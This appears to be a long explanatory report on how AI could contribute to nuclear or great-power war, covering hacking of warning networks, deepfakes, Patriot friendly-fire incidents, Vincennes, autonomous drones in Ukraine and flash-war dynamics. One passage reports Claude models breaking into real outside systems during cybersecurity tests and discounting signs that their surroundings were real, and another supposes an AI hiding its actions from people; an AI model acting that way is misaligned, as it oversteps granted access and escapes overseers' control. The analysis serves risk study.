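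States are the most capable attackers, since they have intelligence services, years to prepare and, in some cases, agents inside the organisations that build the equipment. They have reasons to spy on an enemy's warning system or to blind it in a war. They have little reason to fake a missile attack of their own, because the victim might retaliate against them. The exception is a state that wants two others to fight, which could forge an attack by one on the other. Cold War strategists called a war provoked by a third party a catalytic war.

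A terrorist group or a cult might want a nuclear war for its own sake but would have more trouble breaking into a warning network. AI reduces the skill needed, so the danger from such groups depends largely on how soon strong hacking ability reaches open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards. In 2025 these models were six to ten months behind the best closed ones in AISI's cyber evaluations, and the gap has since narrowed. Help Net Security reports that Haigh puts the gap at four to six months and expects open models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. AISI would not predict whether open models would repeat the most recent jumps. On 5 December 2026 the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, Blaise Metreweli, warned that rogue actors might use AI to attack critical infrastructure and cryptography, but CBS News does not report that she mentioned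 nuclear warning systems.

The third possible attacker is an AI system acting against its operators' wishes. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, because a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their assigned tasks recklessly and had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment in those cases. This suggests that an AI system could do harm without aiming to start a war. A model assigned to test a defence contractor's network might carry on into a military one and be discovered there. Officers would have to work out whether an enemy had sent it, and a government in a crisis might not believe that the intrusion was unintended. Such recklessness is much less likely to lead to a forged missile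 attack, because that would take a long and coordinated deception.

### The obstacles

Nuclear warning networks differ from the test networks in ways that mostly favour the defender. Zero Energy ran on Windows, which is well covered in the public manuals and security research used to train AI models. Warning systems contain old and purpose-built equipment whose documentation is secret. Cooling Tower suggests that unfamiliar equipment does not fully protect a network, but its designers built the simulation to be solvable.

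The isolation of nuclear networks is a further barrier. AISI's models started with a connection to the network they attacked, and the setup error made that connection better than AISI had intended. An attacker outside a nuclear network would first have to get in. Schneider notes that this could require physical access to cables on the enemy's territory, or a position within range of encrypted radio links. An attacker could also tamper with components before delivery, but that would take years of planning. Isolation has failed before. Stuxnet, a cyberweapon discovered in 2010, reached Iranian centrifuge controls that had no internet connection. But states carried out that attack, and AI does little to help an attacker get an agent or an antenna into position.

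AI has more effect on the other half of Schneider's reasoning, that attacks on varied equipment will be slow and expensive because each type needs its own method. At $168 a run, a hundred attempts on a network like Zero Energy would cost $16,800, less than many companies pay for one professional security test. If models become equally good with specialised equipment, variety will protect a network less than it does now. The main difficulty would then be gaining access, and an attacker with access could try many more routes than a human team could.

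The people on duty are also a barrier because they look for reasons to disbelieve an alarm, as officers did in 1980 when the number of missiles on their screens made no sense. An AI-written forgery would probably avoid such an obvious mistake, but it would have more trouble passing checks made outside the network. Officers could telephone a radar crew, if they had time and knew whom to call, or ask why anyone would attack when there is no crisis.

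Defenders can use the same models, and they have advantages that an attacker lacks, including the design documents, lawful access to every machine and the chance to search for flaws first. Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview to try to give them a head start. But a flaw remains a danger until someone repairs it. Haigh advises organisations to make repairs within hours, which would be difficult for a nuclear warning system because engineers have to test each change thoroughly before they trust it. The false alarm of November 1979 began while NORAD was testing new computers, and a rushed repair could also cause a false warning.

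Thomas Fraise, a researcher on nuclear weapons, raises a more basic objection to relying on defence, which is that nobody can prove a system has no flaws. Testers who find no weakness know only that their own methods did not reveal one. An official's claim that a nuclear network is secure therefore rests on the searches made so far, and a better searcher might find something they missed. The Astra models show how quickly this can happen. A defender who had tested Zero Energy with GPT-5.6 Sol would have seen every attack fail, and a few months later would have seen every attack succeed.

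For some programs, mathematical proof can give stronger assurance than testing. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that the core of a small operating system, seL4, did exactly what its specification required. AI now makes such proofs much easier to write, so engineers could use them to protect more of a warning system. But the proof depends on assumptions about the hardware, and the specification may be wrong. It also does not cover the people who run the system, or a contractor who installs a corrupted part. Fraise's argument therefore holds for a whole nuclear network, even if it does not hold for every piece of software in it. The argument does not show how likely a dangerous flaw is, but it supports designing the system so that no single flaw could lead to a launch.

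### Deceiving leaders without hacking

An attacker might be able to deceive leaders without entering the warning network. Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security specialist, argues that deepfakes, which are AI-made videos, images or recordings of things that never happened, could do this. A president who sees a convincing video of an enemy leader announcing a nuclear attack might act on it, or the video might affect how the president interprets an ambiguous warning.

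Early fakes were crude. In March 2022 a fake video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his soldiers to surrender, and Ukrainians quickly recognised it as false. In June 2023 radio and television stations in Russian regions near Ukraine broadcast a fake speech by Putin announcing martial law. The Kremlin denied it the same day. Neither fake changed the course of the war. The second involved hacking, but of broadcasters rather than military networks. Fakes have since become much more convincing, and even a denial within hours would come too late if leaders had only minutes to decide how to respond.

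A deepfake is dangerous mainly because it could make a crisis seem worse just as an ordinary false alarm occurs. Leaders do not normally learn of a missile attack from a video, and a deepfake alone would give them no radar track. But in the earlier Bayes calculation, an alarm became far more believable as the chance of war rose, and a deepfake could raise a leader's estimate of that chance without any real increase. False alarms are rare, so an attacker who could not also cause one would need luck or very good timing.

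Deepfakes can also make phone calls a less reliable check against hacking. An officer who doubts what the screen shows may phone someone to confirm it, and a leader may call the other side on a hotline. If officials know that software can imitate a familiar voice, they have less reason to trust the answer. Codes and callbacks on separate lines would help, but they take time.

### Could such a war end humanity?

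Some people fear that AI could cause human extinction by starting a nuclear war. Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon examined this possibility for RAND, an American research institute, in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They asked whether AI could use nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate to kill everyone. They did not find a scenario in which it clearly would, but they could not rule one out.

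Nuclear war seemed an especially difficult route to human extinction. Vermeer has written that even if an AI system launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions, fallout and climate cooling would probably leave survivors, because people are numerous and widely spread. To cause extinction, an AI system would also need to have that aim, gain control of the necessary physical systems, get people to help it or hide its actions from them, and keep working after they were gone.

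However, a nuclear war could be intolerable even if humanity survived it. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine, as soot from burning cities blocked sunlight and ruined harvests. Other scientists expect less soot to reach the upper atmosphere, and so a smaller famine. Even a much lower toll would be the worst disaster in recorded history.

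Most of RAND's requirements also do not apply if the question is whether AI could help start such a war. People would fire the weapons, so the AI would not need to want a war, launch any missiles or survive afterwards. The AI, or a person using it, would have to mislead those people for a few minutes. The study also appeared before the hacking results of 2026, which make it easier to imagine AI getting into important systems. Those results do not show that AI could get into a nuclear system, or give any reason to expect that a resulting war would kill everyone.

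## Friendly fire by automated Patriot batteries in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The batteries' computers reported missiles that did not exist, without any interference from a hacker, and the soldiers supervising them could have held fire but did not.

Patriot is a ground-based air-defence system made by the American company Raytheon. A battery has a radar, a control station and launchers. Two operators watch a digital map of the sky with icons for friends, foes and unknown objects, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. The computer classifies an object by its flight path and other characteristics, including whether it answers a coded radio challenge.

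In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley draws on more than 35 years' experience with the Patriot system as an engineering psychologist. In semi-automatic mode, a battery fires only if an operator approves, so a human is "in the loop". In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the human is "on the loop" and the battery works as an autonomous weapon.

The logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley thinks that logic suited Safeguard, which would have operated only in a nuclear war, when commanders would accept almost any risk. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among ordinary aircraft, where a computer is more likely to confuse one object with another. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991,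 and the Army came to rely on it.

### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the aircraft displayed on its screen as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The equipment sent an identification challenge by radio and received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and fired, killing the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Barry Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Rhys Williams.

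Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, writes that the battery was in semi-automatic mode, so a soldier had to approve the shot. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), calls the battery's operation "autonomous", but means that it was working apart from its headquarters. The inquiry found failures at almost every stage:

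- **Classification:** The computer's criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, not just those that Iraq might have. A Tornado coming in to land met them.
- **Identification:** The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which answers the radio challenge, had probably lost power without any warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler challenge that all coalition aircraft used, though an IFF set without power might not have answered that either.
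- **Communications:** The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and did not have the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown the Tornado to be friendly.
- **Training:** The Army had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising threats, but not false alarms.

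The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have seemed very dangerous to soldiers who believed a missile was about to hit them. American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules in "perceived self-defense", according to the US Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

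### The F/A-18

Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot thought the radar belonged to an Iraqi battery and destroyed it with a missile, but nobody was hurt.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before any further shots. Hawley explains that they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no launcher could fire until someone switched it back to ready.

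On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. UPI (2003) reported that his last email home had described avoiding Patriot missiles as a major concern. A Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile, and another did the same seconds later. The agreement made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real, according to the military's summary in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

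The officer directing the batteries then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired and killed White.

The accounts differ on what the radars had detected. According to the military's summary, operators mistook White's aircraft for a missile and the command centre ordered the launch. Hawley says that radar interference had created a false track, and that the interceptor found no missile there and homed in on the nearest aircraft. Ding (2024) explains in *Machine Failing* that Patriot radars close together could produce such "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft. If the radars were following White's aircraft, both accounts could be partly right.

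Either way, the second battery's report was a poor check on the first, because both used the same kind of radar and software. Dual phenomenology is meant to avoid this problem in missile warning. In another case, a person provided an outside check. The Register (2004) quotes a witness who saw a Raytheon technician run into a room where soldiers were watching a supposed attack and shout, "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!"

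### Why the power to stop was not enough

Soldiers had several chances to prevent the two shootdowns. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have refused to fire, and the officer on 2 April could have left the launchers on standby. Operators can also abort an interceptor in flight. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting, but Hawley considers this unfair hindsight. The military later said it would not discipline anyone.

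However, the soldiers needed a reason to doubt the computer before they could veto a launch. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw a missile symbol and an unanswered identification challenge on the same console, and had one minute to seek a second opinion over a relayed radio link. On 2 April, the officer could have vetoed the decision to fire only by realising that the order to get ready would cause it.

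Automation bias, which also worries experts on missile warning, made operators less likely to doubt the system. Hawley argues that people are very poor at supervising a machine that is nearly always right. They stop paying close attention, lose practice and take too long to understand its failures. An Army general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." American rules have long required "positive human control" of such systems, but in Hawley's experience this could mean little more than having "a warm body at the system's control station".

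The crews also needed to know how often a missile warning was wrong. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition flights and about 60 Patriot batteries, so there were up to 2.5 million pairings of a flight with a battery. Two shootdowns in that many pairings is an error rate below one in a million. But the batteries engaged only nine real missiles, so two of their 11 targets, or 18 percent, were friendly aircraft.

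The same error rate, roughly one mistaken shot in 20,000 flights, would have very different results in other situations. The flights and missiles in the last two rows are invented, and two events are too few to determine the true rate.

| Situation | Harmless flights | Enemy missiles | Expected mistaken shots | Chance that a target is a real missile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 41,000 | 9 | 2 | 82% |
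| Heavy missile attack | 1,000 | 500 | 0.05 | 99.99% |
| Crisis without an attack | 41,000 | 0 | 2 | 0% |

The board similarly wrote that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but not the war in Iraq. It called for operators to have more control.

Scharre still sees some value in having human operators. Although they missed the first error, they could halt the system once it was clearly malfunctioning, whereas a fully autonomous Patriot might have kept shooting down aircraft until it ran out of missiles. But the operators did not prevent the loss of the F/A-18 ten days after that of the Tornado, and the standby procedure they had adopted contributed to it.

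Scharre calls the shootdowns "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that are bound to happen eventually in complex systems whose parts affect each other quickly. Ding replies that many of the problems were known and fixable. IFF had performed badly in exercises, and tests had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Ding blames a development process that consulted soldiers only when the design was almost finished. The evidence supports Ding on the Tornado, but Scharre's explanation fits the F/A-18 better, because that shootdown resulted from an unusual combination of a false track, a misunderstood order and an aircraft in the wrong place.

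### When automatic fire saves lives

Patriot batteries also did their main job in 2003, which was to stop ballistic missiles. They engaged all nine that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths. Crews let six other Iraqi missiles fall because they were heading for places that did not need protection, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

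A missile that gets through can kill more people than the two mistaken shots did. In 1991 a timing error in Patriot's software let a Scud hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers. Intercepting a ballistic missile involves too many calculations in too little time for people to control each step, and in a large attack they could not keep up. Despite his criticisms, Hawley thinks defending against such attacks requires a high level of automation.

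Closer human control can also leave troops undefended. After White's death the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission, so the order effectively put the batteries out of action. Iraq happened not to fire any more missiles at the areas the batteries were protecting.

Patriot batteries had a more recent success in June 2025, when Iran fired ballistic missiles at Al Udeid air base in Qatar. About 44 American soldiers had stayed to operate two Patriot batteries, according to The War Zone's *Largest Patriot Salvo in U.S. Military History Launched Defending Al Udeid*. CENTCOM's *U.S. and Qatari Forces Successfully Defend Against Iranian Ballistic Missile Attack* (2025) reports that American and Qatari batteries defeated the attack without casualties among their personnel.

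Human judgement does not prevent friendly fire either. In March 2026 a Kuwaiti fighter was suspected of shooting down three American F-15Es, whose six crew members all survived, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. In December "incorrect targeting" by one American aircraft brought down another, an F-16, whose pilot ejected, according to Associated Press' *US military says F-16 went down in the Mideast after 'incorrect targeting'* (2026).

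### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. Its Aegis combat system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship, as an attacking fighter might. They had about four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar to decide whether to fire.

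Official investigators mainly blamed human error under stress. Ding gives more weight to the display, which showed an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. Sailors had to work out the change by comparing readings taken at different times. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the manufacturer, had argued in the 1970s for an indicator that would do this for them. Aegis may also have confused the crew by reassigning the airliner's track number to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier.

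The Patriot crews believed false information, while the Vincennes crew misread correct information, so telling crews to distrust their computers would not be enough. Clearer displays and an independent source of data would have helped in both cases, if the crews had time to use them.

### If the aircraft belonged to a nuclear rival

In a crisis between nuclear powers, before any fighting began, any missile a battery reported would actually be an aircraft or a false track, as in the last row of the table. Commanders would probably restrict automatic fire, but they might still let crews shoot in self-defence. The soldiers who destroyed the Tornado were acting under such a rule.

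The other government would then have to decide whether the attack was deliberate. Britain had the Tornado's wreckage and flight data, and the US Army shared its witness statements, but the results still took 14 months to appear. The American summary on the F/A-18 took 20 months. Russian or Chinese leaders might have only hours to decide, with no access to the battery's records and little reason to believe an American explanation.

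Their forces might also respond before any leader had ordered it. The F-16 pilot in 2003 fired on a Patriot battery from the pilot's own country because its radar had locked onto the plane. If a Russian pilot did the same, the two sides would have begun fighting because of a computer error.

More automation could make such an incident look less like an accident. Scharre warns that autonomous weapons with the same flaw could all fail in the same way, while different people rarely make identical mistakes at once. A government might accept that the loss of one bomber was an error, but the loss of five in an hour would look like the start of a war. If the bombers could carry nuclear weapons, the government might also fear losing its ability to retaliate.

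One mistaken shootdown would still be unlikely to cause a nuclear war. Political scientists disagree about whether wars start by accident, and Dan Reiter, whom Ding cites, argued in 1995 that pre-emptive wars almost never happen. The Soviet shootdown of the Korean airliner in 1983 did not start a war, but it added to the tension before Petrov's false alarm. A mistake by an air-defence battery could likewise make leaders more willing to believe the next false warning.

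## Drones that select their own targets in Ukraine

In Ukraine, both sides have tested drones that fly out and search for something to attack, whereas a Patriot battery in automatic mode fires only at objects that enter its area. Activists say that armed drones have struck targets independently in a few cases but not widely, according to a November 2026 AP report carried by WFTV. Far more often, a person chooses the target and software finishes the attack if the radio link fails.

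### Why jamming pushes drones towards autonomy

Drones cause 70 to 80 percent of the casualties on both sides, according to Shekhovtsov, in *Russia’s War, Artificial Intelligence, and the Race to Delegate Killing*. Most need satellite signals to find their way and a radio link to a pilot. A jammer drowns out these signals with noise, and it has an advantage near the target. Radio power falls with the square of the distance, so a jammer 100 metres from a drone reaches it with far more power than an equally strong transmitter 10 km away:

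(10,000 m ÷ 100 m)² = 10,000 times the power

Pilots therefore often lose control in the last seconds, when the drone most needs steering. One remedy is to connect the drone to the pilot with a long fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed, but the cable's weight reduces the drone's range and explosive load. The alternative is to put steering software on the drone.

Russia also targets Ukraine's drone pilots and has reportedly formed a unit called Rubicon to hunt them, according to RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield*. Ukraine, which has the smaller army, also hopes that one person will eventually manage many drones at once, according to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*.

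### Navigation and lock-on

The simplest kind of autonomy is navigation without satellites. The drone's computer compares the camera image with stored maps and corrects the course, but a person still chooses the target. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, describes this kind of navigation in HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*.

Lock-on software steers a drone through its final approach after the pilot marks a target on the screen, keeping the target in the camera's view. Ukrainian examples include the Hornet and LITAVR drones and the TFL-1, a module that fits several drone models. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes an attack on a warehouse in which Russian jamming had defeated two ordinary drones. The pilot of a third drone, a Bumblebee, locked on to the building and then lost contact, but the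 drone still hit the wall. The Bumblebee's manufacturer counted more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025, but did not say how many hit their targets.

Russia uses very large numbers of drones with lock-on. Its Molniya is a foam and plywood drone that originally cost about $300, and all versions now in mass production have basic machine vision, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with 400 of the more sophisticated Lancet, which costs around $50,000. The Molniya's basic software follows a moving shape that stands out from its background. It does not recognise what the shape is, so it would not detect the mistake if it switched from a tank to a passing car.

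Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of these ranges, an army would need about seven drones per hit without autonomous guidance and about 1.3 with it. No public trial confirms these figures, and they probably vary widely with weather, target and jamming.

Ukraine also uses such software for defence. According to Ukrinform's *New Ukrainian drone system automates 95% of Shahed interceptions*, a system tested in combat near Kharkiv automates 95 percent of the work of intercepting Shaheds, Russia's long-range attack drones. The operator still selects the target and authorises the attack.

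### Independent search and selection

The best-documented attack by a self-targeting drone killed a university student and two men in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that Russian operators programmed a Molniya drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where its software was to pick the exact target, probably propane tanks. The drone hit a wall on its approach and exploded.

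The drones that struck the city carried cameras and small Nvidia computers, but investigators found no antenna on them. The computer from the fatal attack was not encrypted, so investigators could examine its terrain images and target-recognition code. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) adds that the drone in that attack flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals.

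The missing antenna is strong evidence that nobody was steering the drone, but a drone flying to preset coordinates does not need an antenna either. The claim that the drone selected its own target therefore depends on its code, which only Ukrainian experts are known to have examined. New York Times reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the computer model. A person had also chosen the petrol station, which left the software a narrow choice of targets.

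Russia's V2U drone may be more autonomous. When Ukrainian military intelligence described it in June 2025, Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) treated its autonomy as unconfirmed. Early examples had mobile-phone modems that an operator might have used to control them. Those recovered in October and November had no modem or other external link, and CSIS concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone in combat.

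CSIS also describes a May 2025 incident in which seven V2Us left their planned route, circled a group of vehicles and civilians, and attacked. This is weaker evidence, because V2Us still had modems then and a person could have redirected them. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* adds a technical reason for doubt, which is that software can easily learn to recognise a tank or a howitzer, but both armies also use civilian vehicles, which look the same whether they carry soldiers or families.

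Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until mid-2026, said that Ukraine had carried out test strikes in Crimea with a drone that chooses its own targets and has no radio connection to a pilot, but that the drone was not in mass production (*Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). Nobody has reported deaths from those strikes.

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, says an earlier test killed people. In 2024 ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). The drones sent back no video. The company later sent piloted drones to look, and they found two dead soldiers and a destroyed truck, according to Niles's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. Something else could have killed them on such a busy front.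 Kokhanovskyy also had a product to promote, and the Ukrainian military did not answer questions about the test.

| Type of autonomy | What a person does | Examples | Evidence of use in combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation without satellites | Chooses the target | Ukrainian map-matching drones; Russian V2U | Good: users' accounts and recovered parts |
| Lock-on | Marks the target on a screen | Ukrainian Hornet, LITAVR and Bumblebee; Russian Molniya and Lancet | Strong: routine use by both sides |
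| Independent search and selection | Sets the area and the types of target | Russian V2U and newer Molniya; Ukrainian test drones | Fair for Russia, from recovered parts; thin for Ukraine, from statements |

### The disputed precedent in Libya

Many accounts place the first autonomous attack in Libya in March 2020. A United Nations panel of experts wrote in 2021 that forces allied with the government had "hunted down" retreating fighters with drones and with autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter. The panel said the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator.

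The panel described what the Kargu-2 could do, but did not say that it had selected a target by itself in Libya or killed anyone. Its manufacturer, STM, said the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. STM had a reputation to protect, and its earlier advertising had promoted the drone's autonomy, so neither its denial nor its advertising is good evidence. The drones recovered in Ukraine are much better evidence of what such weapons do.

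### How smaller wars could draw in great powers

Self-targeting drones did not cause the war in Ukraine, which began before either side is known to have used them there. The argument that they could help cause a larger one concerns future crises. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, describe how a smaller war might lead to one between great powers:

Risk of great-power war = rate of smaller wars × chance that great powers join opposite sides × chance that their involvement escalates × chance that efforts to calm the crisis fail

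Because the terms multiply, modest increases in several of them can raise the total risk substantially. As an illustration, if autonomous weapons raised each of the last three terms by a quarter, the total risk would nearly double (1.25³ ≈ 1.95). Kempkey and colleagues judge it somewhat likely that this route will make great-power war more probable, but say they are judging only the direction of the change, not its size. Autonomous weapons could affect these terms in four main ways.

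### A lower political cost

A government that sends machines puts fewer of its own people in danger, so it may use force more readily. Remotely piloted drones already offer much of this advantage. Autonomy adds to it by moving pilots away from the front and letting a few people launch large attacks.

However, losing a drone creates less pressure to retaliate than losing soldiers. In war games run by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, players were less inclined to escalate after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft. After Iran shot down an American drone in 2019, President Trump said that a person on board would have made "a big, big difference", and he called off a retaliatory strike. When a Russian fighter brought down an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea in March 2023, the United States protested but did not retaliate.

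More frequent armed encounters raise the risk of war, while a lower chance that each one escalates reduces it, and nobody knows which effect is larger. If drones made encounters five times as common but each was only a third as likely to escalate, the total risk would rise by two-thirds (5 × ⅓ ≈ 1.67). If they only doubled the number of encounters, with the same drop in escalation, the risk would fall by a third. Governments may overlook a wrecked drone, but they would show less restraint if it had killed soldiers before it was lost.

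### Attacks on the wrong country

A self-targeting drone could stray across a border and attack a country that is not in the war. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that an error during a 200 km flight could make a drone a threat to friendly forces or civilians. If its estimated position drifted by 1 percent of the distance flown, it would be 2 km off course by the end. Map-matching can correct this drift, but it is less reliable over water, snow or featureless fields.

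Weapons from this war have already entered NATO countries. In November 2022 a stray missile, which Poland and NATO attributed to Ukrainian air defence, killed two people in a Polish village. About 20 Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. OSW reports that in July 2026 Romanian fighter jets shot down three drones that had violated Romania's airspace. No public evidence shows that any of these weapons selected its own targets.

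None of these incidents led to fighting between Russia and NATO, which suggests that governments can tolerate a few mistakes when they have time to investigate. The electric V2U's range of about 40 to 60 km also limits the danger, since most launches could not reach a NATO country. Shaheds can fly more than 1,000 km, so adding self-targeting software to them would remove this limit. In NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026), the Ukrainian defence adviser Serhii Beskrestnov says this is only a matter of time.

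Autonomy would make it harder to show that an attack was a mistake, because investigators would have no pilot to question and a government could blame a deliberate attack on software. But the drone's computer might survive, as one did in Zaporizhzhia, and contain the route and the list of targets. If the other country recovered the computer and trusted its data, that evidence could help show that the attack was a mistake.

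### Flash war

On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. Automated trading programs had reacted to one another's sales faster than people could understand what was happening. In a "flash war", opposing autonomous weapons would react to each other in a similar way. One side's system might mistake a radar signal for the start of an attack and fire, the other side's would fire back, and the exchange could grow before a commander knew about it.

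Speed alone would not make the exchange grow. Suppose that each shot provokes k shots in reply, starting from a single shot:

Shots in round n = kⁿ

If each shot draws an average of 1.5 shots in reply, the twelfth round has about 130 shots. Commanders would have two hours to stop the fighting before that point if each round took ten minutes, but only two minutes if each took ten seconds. If each shot draws an average of 0.8 shots in reply, the exchange ends after about five shots in total, however fast the machines are. Military planners could therefore reduce the danger by limiting how a weapon may respond, even if they cannot slow it down.

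There is no known case of a flash war. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that the speed, autonomy and potential unpredictability of military AI create new paths to escalation, but their argument is general and does not draw on combat between autonomous weapons. The American F-16 that destroyed part of a friendly Patriot battery in 2003 shows how a radar signal can provoke an attack, but a pilot decided to fire.

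The drones in Ukraine are poorly suited to such a spiral because people launch them, they take many minutes to reach their targets, and each can attack only once. A flash war is more plausible between air-defence batteries, warships or armed uncrewed aircraft that operate close together in a crisis. These systems would also run out of ammunition, which might end the exchange, but people would already have died.

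The comparison with the stock market is too reassuring in one way. In 2010, an exchange's safeguard paused trading in a key futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Two hostile armed forces have no shared operator who could pause both sides, and either side might fear losing its weapons if it stopped first.

People could also react at nearly machine speed while formally keeping control. Ukraine's DELTA and Russia's Svod are battlefield systems that combine reports from drones and other sensors to help commanders attack within minutes. Both sides claim that a commander makes the final choice. Marina Miron, a researcher at King's College London, told Al Jazeera that outsiders cannot verify this and that commanders under pressure often do what AI suggests (also quoted in Dominican Republic Post, *‘Attacks will be fully autonomous’*, 2026). Researchers have studied crises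 at this speed mainly in simulations.

### Swarms against nuclear forces

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate, so that it can continue if it loses some members. If swarms could find and destroy a government's missile launchers, bombers or submarines, that government might lose confidence in its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack and have more reason to launch on warning or strike first.

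Operation Spiderweb showed that small drones can destroy nuclear-capable bombers, but the bombers were parked in known places, and people chose them. Mobile missile launchers are a harder problem because they move and hide. Suppose that a launcher could be anywhere within 100 km of its base, an area of about 31,400 km². A drone with a range of 50 km and a camera that covers a strip 1 km wide can search 50 km²:

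31,400 ÷ 50 ≈ 630 drones

The number of drones needed could be much lower if the launcher had to stay near roads, or higher if it moved during the search or hid under trees. Attackers would also have to get them all within range, deep inside a nuclear-armed country. Ukraine spent well over a year preparing to smuggle in fewer than a fifth as many for Spiderweb.

The swarms seen so far are small. CSIS reports that V2Us fly in groups of six or seven, and infers that they may recognise each other by markings painted on their wings. It found no evidence that Russia had fielded the larger swarms that the manufacturer Kronshtadt had promoted since 2021. Small drones cannot hunt submerged submarines, and the V2U's warhead of up to 3 kg would do little damage to a hardened missile silo. Swarms therefore do not yet threaten a large country's ability to retaliate. States with few launchers, such as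 North Korea, have more reason to worry, and they might act on that fear before anyone has built a swarm that could destroy their launchers.

### The build-up

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command, to be led by a four-star officer. In his memo on the plan, Project Agincourt, Hegseth argues that cheap, precise weapons built in huge numbers now threaten expensive ships, aircraft and vehicles, according to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026). The Army is creating its own command for autonomous systems and wants uncrewed artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems in service by fiscal 2028.

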